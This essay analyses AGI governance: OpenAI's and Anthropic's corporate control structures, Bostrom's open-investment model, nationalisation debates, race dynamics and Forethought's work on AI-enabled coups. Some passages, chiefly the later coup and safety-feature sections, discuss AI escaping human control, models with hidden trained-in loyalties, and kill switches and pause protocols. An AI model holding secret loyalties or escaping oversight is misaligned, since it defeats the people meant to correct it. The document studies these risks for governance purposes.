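OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than doing essentially all intellectual work. OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger might be that the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

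OpenAI said it made the promise because developers racing at the end would have no time for precautions, which is also the worry behind the race models. By the Armstrong model's figures, the promise would help greatly if OpenAI were the leader's only rival, but very little if several others kept racing.

It is doubtful that OpenAI would keep the promise today. In 2025 Bostrom still listed commitments to step aside for a competing AGI project as something that could complicate an AI company's stock market listing. But a charter is a published policy, not a contract with a rival, so a competitor such as Anthropic probably could not sue to make OpenAI stop. OpenAI would also decide whether the other project shared its values, took enough care and was close enough to AGI.

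The promise is worded for a race with a clear leader, and in late 2026 there isn't one. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, OpenAI could reasonably say that Anthropic was not going to reach it first. Even if another company were clearly ahead, helping it might mean handing over chips, staff and research, and OpenAI's investors and the competition authorities could object. The promise therefore depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI's leaders want to keep it.

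### The board that dismissed Altman

In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making subsidiary, and the nonprofit's board kept legal control of it. On 17 November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

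More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

An outside review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Directors with full legal power had failed to get rid of a chief executive whom the staff and investors wanted to keep. The episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model, but a board that tried to stop a profitable model on safety grounds would probably face opposition from the same groups.

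### OpenAI since the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 percent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft had about 27 percent.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, accepted the change on conditions. On safety questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and a committee of the foundation can stop a release. Unlike the charter, this agreement was made with public officials. Its weakness is that nearly the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation's directors are mostly supervising themselves.

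The conditions could also change. An expert told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it harder to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

In his lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the founding mission, but the suit did not prevent the restructuring. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to block the conversion before trial, and Altman was still running the restructured company in August 2026.

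### Altman's case against a single superintelligence

That August, Altman warned that a handful of companies or people might come to control AI and leave everyone else without a say. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in...* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he also worries about AI escaping human control, but thinks this fear could itself concentrate power, because frightened people will give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley took the remark as a dig at Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has called for more government regulation.

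Altman went further in an autumn interview on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*. As Parekh reports, Altman would rather see "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. He thinks society is robust because many people work together and keep one another in check. He used to worry that AI was heading towards one central mind, but now thinks teams of AI agents that check and compete with one another are more promising. Parekh agrees, and once wrote that in a world of billions of AIs, any one of them would be as unlikely to take over as any one human.

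Altman's argument favours several developers only if the trillion AIs come from several developers, and he was mainly describing how many AIs there should be. People can check one another partly because they have different interests and upbringings and nobody designed them all. A trillion copies of one GPT model would have the same training, and if that training had left a flaw or a secret loyalty, they would probably all have it. OpenAI would also have set their limits. Under its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, businesses adapt the model within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct it within the limits businesses set.

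Altman said that confining powerful models works up to a point and that monitoring them works somewhat beyond that, but that people will eventually need real confidence that the models want humans to stay in control. He did not claim that numbers alone would make AI safe. OpenAI's practice is less open than the future he describes. It released two open-weight models in 2025 but has kept its most powerful ones closed.

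### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven founders came from OpenAI, and they too wanted someone other than investors to choose the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who helped design the trust, described a group of experts who would gradually gain the power to elect most of Anthropic's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

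Critics doubted that the trust could do anything investors disliked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online essay, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Turning the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shares. But the trust agreement was still private, and loops presumed it contained some way for a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust.

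### The founders' 50.1 percent

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company described a "novel capital and corporate governance structure", which added a special share for the founders. Anthropic closed the sale on 20 November, after investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Those shares were about 6 percent of the company at the valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion that newspapers reported.

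| Holder | Power | What ends or changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No end date |
| The seven founders, through one share | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors | Ends when fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | The other 49.9%, together with everyone else who holds ordinary shares | Decides general votes if the founders deadlock or their share lapses |
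| Amazon, Google and other partners | A share of profits but no general vote | The shares usually gain votes if an unrelated buyer acquires them |
| Employees, through a special class | A vote on a few narrow matters | No vote on general matters |

The founders' share has no claim on profits, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that they could give away 98 percent and still keep the vote. Anthropic warned buyers in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

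However, if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes split the same way as the ordinary shares, so the other shareholders would decide the matter. This should be rare while there are seven founders, because at least four will vote the same way on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains. If one founder left, the remaining six could tie.

Founders of technology companies often keep control in a similar way. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The trust is unusual, however. The founders can win any general vote but cannot use their votes to elect the trust's four directors, so the two powers cannot be combined into a single percentage of control.

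The founders' share probably makes the trust safer from investors, since outside shareholders can no longer win a general vote against the founders. That may not hold if the private trust agreement counts votes differently. The founders' share also leaves the founders as the people most able to obstruct the trust.

### If the trust and the founders disagreed

If Anthropic's founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe, the trustees could not directly forbid it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise, and they can choose directors who would overrule or replace the chief executive.

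The trustees have a majority on paper, with four directors to the founders' three. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, describes a check on one of the four. When the trust appoints this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. The trustees could therefore freely replace only three of their directors. If employees voted to keep the fourth, and that director sided with the founders' three, the founders would have a four-to-three majority.

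Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had no formal say, but they still reversed the board's decision within days. Anthropic has given its employees a vote on the director who could decide such a dispute. They might side with the trust, since many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI. But many own shares and could lose money if a model were halted.

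In October one of the trust's four board seats was empty, so its directors held three of the six filled seats. Under the charter at the time, Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote if the board split evenly. The trustees could have avoided this by filling the seat.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trustees choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. In October, four of the five places were filled, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. These people would probably notice a financial scandal or a reckless military contract, but to judge whether a model was safe, they would depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them.

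The structure does protect the founders if they decide to be careful. In a letter published with the prospectus, they kept the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if Anthropic lost ground to competitors. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, notes that their example was the model they initially held back because of its cyber abilities. Shareholders could not vote the founders out for holding back another model or for moving too fast, and Vonk concludes that the remaining oversight has to come from governments.

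Once enough founders are gone, public shareholders will elect three directors and the trust will still elect four. But if this happens after AGI arrives, the founders will already have made the most important decisions.

### How open global investment would work

Bostrom proposed his model mainly as an alternative to nationalisation. Individuals, pension funds, charities and governments around the world would buy the shares, perhaps with a limit such as 20 percent for any one country. The host government would set the safety rules.

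The wide ownership is meant to give rival countries a share of the profits and some control, which might make them less desperate to win a race. It is also meant to give powerful people, at home and abroad, a personal reason to oppose anyone who tried to seize the company. Multinational firms sometimes seek the same protection on a smaller scale by taking on prominent local families as partners when they build expensive plants in countries with weak courts.

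Bostrom expects that a government would be strongly tempted to seize a successful AGI company, because the company would make enormous profits, matter to national security and employ few voters. He therefore wants the host government to promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Laws or treaties could back these promises. The company could also keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad, where its home government could not easily take them.

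His most elaborate safeguard is a shared kill switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them sent regular signed messages. If the host government broke its promises, any six countries could shut the data centres down by stopping their messages, but fewer than six could not.

These protections are in tension with the safety rules, because the same government must be able to halt the company's work without being able to take over the company. An order to stop selling its best model could cost investors as much as a punitive tax. A court would have to decide, possibly within days, whether a particular order was a safety measure or a seizure.

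Bostrom takes no side between one AGI company and several, but he notes that if there are several and one refuses to build something harmful, a competitor may sell it instead. Anyone who wants both the government and the leading developer to have a large influence over AGI therefore has a reason to prefer one company, or very few. If there are several, investors could buy shares in all the likely winners.

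He also considered some objections:

- China or another rival might build its own AGI anyway, because the United States could refuse to sell it the best systems. Bostrom agrees that shares would not prevent this today. He replies that a rival would have even more reason to build its own if it faced a state project or a private company that it could not invest in.
- People in poor countries could afford very few shares. Bostrom accepts this too, and suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them. He adds that they would have even less influence over an American state project.
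- Regulators may be too slow. Bostrom's answer is a close working relationship between the company and the government, possibly with officials inside the company. He concedes that the faster AI develops, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of the few people in charge.

The last concession is a problem for the whole model, because a vote at an annual meeting is no use in a crisis that lasts three weeks. Wide ownership may help make the race calmer beforehand, but shareholders will have less influence over the most important decisions than over any others.

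### Is world share ownership more equal than a state project?

Bostrom used the Gini coefficient to test the common assumption that a public project would be fairer than a private company. The coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same share, to 1, when one person has everything.

For a US state project, he assumed that all Americans would have equal stakes and everyone else would have none. The Gini coefficient is 1 − p when a fraction p of people share something equally and the rest get none. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so the coefficient is about 0.96.

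For open investment, Bostrom started with the coefficient for the world's wealth, about 0.89. Shares are less evenly spread than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of listed shares but only about 35 percent of all wealth. He therefore estimated 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, which is high but still below 0.96, meaning ownership would be more equal. He thought the real difference between the two would be larger, because many countries would tax the profits and spend the money on their citizens.

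The arithmetic is right, but readers cannot tell from one number where the inequality lies. In the state project, 4.2 percent of the world's people hold equal stakes, so no group of 1 percent could own more than about 24 percent of it. The richest 1 percent already own almost half of the world's wealth and probably more than half of its shares. Open investment would include many people whom a state project leaves out, but it would also give the very rich a much bigger share. Someone whose main fear is a takeover by a small group might reasonably prefer the state project, provided that it answered to all Americans, which Bostrom thought it might fail to do.

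The comparison also treats profits and influence as if people received them in the same proportions. Profits are proportional to shares, but in a majority vote, someone with 50.1 percent of the votes decides everything. If Bostrom's AGI Corp had a billion ordinary shares and two million founder shares with 1,000 votes each, the founders would own 0.2 percent of the company and have two-thirds of the votes. Bostrom did say that profits and votes should ideally both be widely distributed.

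Anthropic is an extreme case because seven founders and four serving trustees choose its whole board. If those 11 people share control equally and the rest of the world's eight billion people have none, the coefficient rounds to 1 even at eight decimal places. The state project's coefficient would also round to 1, since a president and a few officials would run it. The two differ in who can dismiss the people in charge. Americans, but not foreigners, can vote a president out, whereas nobody who bought Anthropic's shares in November can vote out its founders.

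Bostrom compared large fund managers to elected representatives. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in the biggest American companies, on behalf of the people whose money they manage. Savers can at least move their money to another fund, but a fund manager with Anthropic shares has no more power over the founders than a single saver does.

### How far Anthropic's listing fits the model

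Bostrom thought the industry of 2025 already resembled his model in some ways. Anthropic's listing brings ownership closer to that model, since anyone with access to the American stock market can now buy a share. Anthropic also put about 5 percent of the company into a fund for public benefit, much like the charitable shareholders Bostrom wanted, although the fund's shares carry no vote.

The small investors whom Bostrom had in mind bought very few shares. Anthropic made up to 80 million shares available to retail investors in nine European countries. According to Vonk, European and Swiss retail investors bought 9.7 million, less than 1 percent of the shares sold. It is unclear whether demand was low or the banks allocated the shares to other investors.

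Bostrom warned that an ordinary listing would expose an AI company to activist investors who might not understand why it had turned down billions in profit. One way he mentioned to make a listing acceptable to such a company was to have several share classes, which would leave the founders with a large degree of control. Anthropic solved the problem by giving up the part of Bostrom's model in which foreigners get a say, but foreign investors still have a financial stake. A pension fund in Norway or Singapore would lose money if the US government seized Anthropic, so it would oppose a seizure whether or not its votes count.

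Votes have not been the main way for large shareholders to gain influence either. After the offering Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, with no general vote. But companies that supply Anthropic with chips and computing capacity, including Google, have contracts that set when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. He found no sign that a supplier had used its contract to put pressure on the company. Still, a supplier that could withhold chips would have more influence than a shareholder who could only vote and would be outvoted.

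Smaller investors have one legal tool. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. At the offer price that is about 24,000 shares, which a charity or a small country could afford. But the law gives directors wide discretion, so a suit would probably succeed only if the board had ignored its mission altogether.

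Anthropic's foreign shareholders also lack the protections against the host government that Bostrom considered essential. No treaty or law prevents another export-control order like the one of June 2026. With a single letter, the US government can bar a Dutch shareholder in Anthropic from using the company's products.

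## A single government project to build AGI

Some writers, politicians and advisers want the US government to take charge of building AGI rather than only give orders to private companies. It could do this by merging the leading companies' work into one project or by taking over the companies. The government would then be the developer, and someone else would have to check its safety standards.

### "The Project" and the commission's recommendation

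Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version of the idea in June 2024. "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence. He expected superintelligence to bring a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of this view, quotes his claim that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't."

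That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Katzke and Futerman observed a month later that the idea had so far had little effect on policy. Most of Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require racing to build one particular system.

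Security is another reason for government involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights.

### The argument over nationalisation in 2026

Altman said in March 2026 that he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The head of the software company Palantir warned that an industry that both took people's office jobs and refused to help the military would be nationalised.

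Milder proposals had also appeared by June. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company, and senior officials in the Trump administration had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a cut of the profits. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked Republicans for giving the federal government stakes in private firms after calling Democrats socialists.

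In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich owners should not control, and argued that the government should take over the companies building it. He noted that a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and kept working there. When some readers took the column for a call to bail the companies out, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. France paid large sums for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s, but Ackerman sees AI as a struggle over sovereignty that the public has to win.

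Ackerman also attacked a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting. The bill would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. He described this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That description is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms acceptable. But Anthropic was helping to write the limit that would apply to its own products.

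Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. Thierer argues that people find out which ideas work through competition, and notes that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago. He also argues that officials who co-owned the industry would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support, and that companies would then compete for political favour. He would deal with the risks through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

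Thierer's argument is good for most AI products but weaker for a system that could do irreversible harm, where a mistake might be discovered too late for the market to correct it. Ackerman dislikes how closely AI companies already work with the security agencies, but the public ownership he proposes would bring the technology even closer to those agencies unless Congress or the courts could keep control.

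Neither proposal determines how many developers there should be. The government could own half of each of five companies that still competed, or it could shut down all but one private company.

### What the US government has done

By early December 2026, the government had not merged the AI companies or taken one over. It had used its power over them in other ways, including in the June export-control order, the dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, and the National Security Agency's request about cryptography.

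In late September, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that leaves audits to the companies' own boards, which is nearly the opposite of a government takeover. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, described the commitment as turning self-regulation into state policy.

Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His appointment suggests that the White House sees superintelligence largely as a security matter. But the task force is not a developer, and in November Anthropic released new models and sold shares to the public as an independent company.

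If a president wanted a single project, the most likely legal tool would be the Defense Production Act, which Ackerman also favours. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and services and make companies accept contracts needed for national defence. The government could use it to claim nearly all the computing power that frontier models need. Private companies would keep their shares and offices but could no longer train such models, so the effect would be close to nationalisation.

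Lawyers disagree about whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills on his own authority, even though the United States was at war in Korea. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, which is a serious obstacle to Ackerman's plan to pay nothing.

### Racing, power and theft

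Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote the most careful comparison of one Western project with several, the research note that Forethought published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. By centralisation they mean either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. They considered three things that would change:

| | Effect of merging | What could offset it | Verdict |
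|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Western companies stop racing each other, and pooled chips may lengthen the lead over China | China may speed up, and the merged project may be slow | Probably less racing in the West, unclear for China |
| Power concentration | One project gains resources, loses its rivals and grows closer to the government | Rules could make it share access and limit what it may do | More concentration, by a little or a lot |
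| Security against theft | Fewer systems to guard, with more money and government help | Spies may attack sooner and harder | Unclear |

Counterintuitively, faster American progress could make the race to AGI calmer, because a country with a longer lead can slow down later without falling behind. Merging American projects might speed up progress by pooling chips, but the merged project could also be more bureaucratic and have fewer new ideas. China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan.

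In 2026 Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones on average. If a merger increased that gap to, hypothetically, twelve months, the project would have more time for safety work before China caught up. If China responded and cut the gap to, hypothetically, four months, the project would have less time than the companies have now. Because a merger could have either effect, Hadshar and Davidson would not say whether it would help, though their best guess is that racing with China would get worse. They also think regulation could reduce racing between Western companies without a merger, so the merger's main benefit may be available with fewer drawbacks.

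They are more confident about how a single project would affect power. They expect any AGI developer to work closely with the US government, but the president and a limited number of senior officials could give each project more attention if there were fewer of them. Their main doubt about written limits on a merged project is whether anything would stop it from ignoring them once it was very powerful, and they had seen no plan that resolved this well enough.

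Merging AI developers into a single government project would probably make model weights harder for criminals and weaker states to steal, which would help stop dangerous models from spreading widely. It would be less likely to keep them from China, which has some of the best spies and would have more reason than anyone to use them. The government could also give several separate companies the same protection, or require them to meet the same security standard.

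Hadshar and Davidson concluded that it is very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad. Their tentative guess is that it would probably be bad overall, because of power concentration. They also think it matters less how many projects there are than how well the government runs or regulates them. They listed several ways they could be wrong, including these:

- The government might be able to secure one project but not several.
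- Regulation might fail to slow the race between Western companies.
- China might lack the computing power to respond.
- Somebody might design a single project whose limits would hold.

Some people accept that a single project has drawbacks but think it is inevitable, and therefore want to start early and design it well. One reason they give is cost. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. For example, if AGI costs $200 billion to train and earns $500 billion, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit.

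The other reasons are that the leading developer may get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, and that the government will want control. To limit the leader's advantage, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. A government can also be heavily involved through defence contracts without merging AI projects.

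### More projects, more chances of a misaligned system

One of several published replies to the research note compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn of safe and unsafe systems. Each additional project is another draw, which raises the risk of catastrophe if a single misaligned system could cause one. If every project had an independent 10 percent chance of producing such a system, the risk would be 10 percent with one project and about 41 percent with five.

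This argument uses the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse, and it also depends on the projects failing independently. The number of chances for failure also depends on how many powerful models people build, and one project could build many. A merged project that released five generations in a hurry might be as dangerous as five companies that released one each. The argument is therefore strongest for a merger that leads to fewer frontier models.

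Another reply was that several projects are only as secure as the least secure one, because a thief needs to steal from only one. This is a fair objection to Forethought's optimism about protecting several companies, at least if the least secure company's models are nearly as good as the best.

One reader of Hadshar and Davidson thought that a merger would slow AI progress a great deal, and that they had missed the most important point in its favour. Another gave the example of nuclear fusion, which many groups worked on in the 1960s and which progressed more slowly after the field concentrated on one approach. But the difficulty of fusion may explain both the slow progress and the need for large, expensive projects. Thierer also predicts that AI would progress much more slowly under government control, and regards this as a reason not to nationalise it. For someone who thinks safety research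 needs more time, slower progress is a reason to nationalise, provided that China slows down too.

Another reply was about how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson estimated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment at below 10 percent and had not modelled the trade-off. Suppose a merger would cut this risk by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If someone puts the misalignment risk at 10 percent, the merger would remove only two points of it, but someone who puts it at 50 percent would see ten points removed for the same five added, and would reasonably favour the merger.

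Finally, somebody would have to run the project. One reader had begun drafting a similar analysis but stopped weighing the benefits of a US-led project after considering whom the president might appoint. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a good single project and good regulation of several projects both depend on the same government doing its job well.

### Why a race to superintelligence could defeat itself

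Katzke and Futerman object to the purpose of a Manhattan Project for AI. They accept, for the sake of argument, its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to protect themselves. They argue that, under these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war, because if China believed that an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have good reason to attack the data centres first, perhaps with conventional weapons or a cyberattack. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this risk in only three ways. China might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or China might think it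 could still win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no spare time for safety. Espionage makes an attack harder to avoid, because poor security would let China keep up, while good security would make attacking more tempting.

The second danger is that the country loses control of the system. If the system could defeat any army, that would include the country's own. The country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very quickly, since rivals would otherwise keep up or interfere in time, but that speed would also leave researchers the least time to learn how to control it.

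The third danger is that a project working fast and in secret could end democracy in the United States, which supporters want the project to save from Chinese authoritarianism. This could happen even if the project wins and the system obeys, because its controllers would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would too. Based on the figures in their paper, one country's payoffs would be:

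| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(The paper prints the 0 and the 2 the other way round. That would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts the paper's own description.)

If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing. It should therefore hold back if p is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if inspectors missed some violations.

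The result depends on valuing winning alone at 2. If it were worth 12, each country would do better by racing whatever its rival did, so both would race even though both would be better off if neither did. Anyone who thinks the United States could win without a war, keep control of the system and remain a democracy will put the value well above 2. Aschenbrenner's supporters and critics disagree mainly about how much winning alone is worth.

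Another example in the paper shows why a careful government might still race. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it does not, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which the United States considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would build the system. If an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to 5 percent, the same government would hold back.

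Such an agreement would need verification. Inspection works best when military uses of a technology look different from civilian ones and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project meets both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres and nobody would yet be using its product. They admit this could change if developers learned to train such systems in scattered or smaller centres.

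Hastings-Woodhouse is less optimistic, pointing out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces to distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one. Inspectors could find the data centres easily enough, but by 2026 identifying what was running inside them seemed the more serious difficulty, because the companies closest to superintelligence were selling earlier versions of the same technology to the public.

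The argument is about racing, so it does not rule out every government project. A merged project would avoid much of the danger if it moved slowly and could show China that it was doing so. But the commission recommended a project "dedicated to racing".

### How AI could help a small group seize power

Dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. If enough of them refuse, they can stop a coup. Highly capable AI could replace many of these soldiers and officials.

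In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe two risks. The more familiar one is that people build superhuman AI that wants power for itself and takes it. The other is that a small group controls the AI, which takes power for the group. They consider the second risk about as important as the first and much more neglected. In their longer Forethought report of the same name, they identify heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt such a coup, and warn that it could happen even in established democracies.

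They describe three ways in which AI makes a coup easier:

- *Loyal AI workforces.* A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the president and not the law. A human officer might refuse to arrest the opposition, but these systems would not.
- *Hidden loyalties.* Someone who had trained a secret loyalty into a model could wait until the army and the government relied on it. The model might also help to build its successors and pass the loyalty on.
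- *Exclusive access.* A few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks until they were strong enough to take over.

A single government project would put the head of state in charge of the developer, and there would be no rivals to expose a hidden loyalty in its models or push it to share them. Forethought's recommendations include auditing models for such loyalties, sharing frontier systems with several groups, and having governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. A merged project could do the first two, but the third requires other developers to still be in business.

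Cotra worried in June 2026 that a company might become stronger than its government. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a later post in Forethought's newsletter by the pseudonymous writer nonplus, attributes more of the risk to governments. It estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, and heads of government play a part in more than half of that 23 percent. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of a company account for only about 8 percent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

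These figures assume that somebody builds superintelligence this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers want. A reader who thinks there is an even chance of both would roughly halve the 23 percent before comparing it with other risks. The ranges are wide, and they combine the writer's gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings, so the difference between 23 and, say, 15 percent means very little. The explanation of why governments are more dangerous than companies is more useful than the numbers.

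The estimates are relevant to the choice between one project and several, though they do not compare the two. A government project would make the second route easier because it would bring an elected leader and the leading developer together from the start. It might make the first route less likely if it kept the democracies ahead. Anyone who thinks this reduction in risk is larger than the increase has to trust the democracy running the project for as long as the project lasts.

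### Seven safety features and who would enforce them

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a single project. She asks how to make one safer if it happens, and proposes seven features:

1. *Reporting.* Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. An urgent channel would resemble the one that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.
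2. *Pauses.* Any technical worker could stop a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt.
3. *A board.* Civilian experts would have legal power from Congress to approve or refuse each major step. Before training a model, using it inside the project or giving it access to more systems, the staff would have to show that this was safe and win more than a simple majority of the board.
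4. *Audits and risk estimates.* One team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check that people followed the rules. Another would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage.
5. *A geopolitics division.* It would track China's real progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights, threats of war and an attempted coup inside the project.
6. *A verification project.* A national laboratory would develop ways to check that countries were keeping to an agreement on AI.
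7. *A plan for automated research.* The board would limit how much authority AI researchers had and how far they could speed up the work.

A clear advantage of a single project is that it could set one threshold for pausing without losing to another American company, though it could still lose to China. Competing companies that promise to pause at a dangerous level of capability may relax the promise if a less careful rival gets ahead, and Anthropic's policy in 2024 explicitly allowed this.

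The features would also slow the project. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone yet knows how to prove that a very advanced model is safe, so she thinks pauses would probably be necessary. A government that had founded the project to beat China would have a strong motive to weaken the board the first time it refused to approve a model.

Congress could give the board legal authority, but a president could still weaken or ignore it. The board's proposed membership follows the model of two nuclear safety bodies, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. A president with a friendly Senate could gradually appoint members who would approve the president's plans. Inspectors general are also vulnerable, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. Congress could cut off funding and a court could order a halt, but either would take effect only if the people running the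 data centres complied, and they would work for the president.

Hastings-Woodhouse leaves power concentration outside the scope of her proposals, apart from limiting the board to technical questions and planning a response to an internal coup. The response might involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That could work against a rogue project manager, but military intervention might not work if the president led the coup, because the president commands the military.

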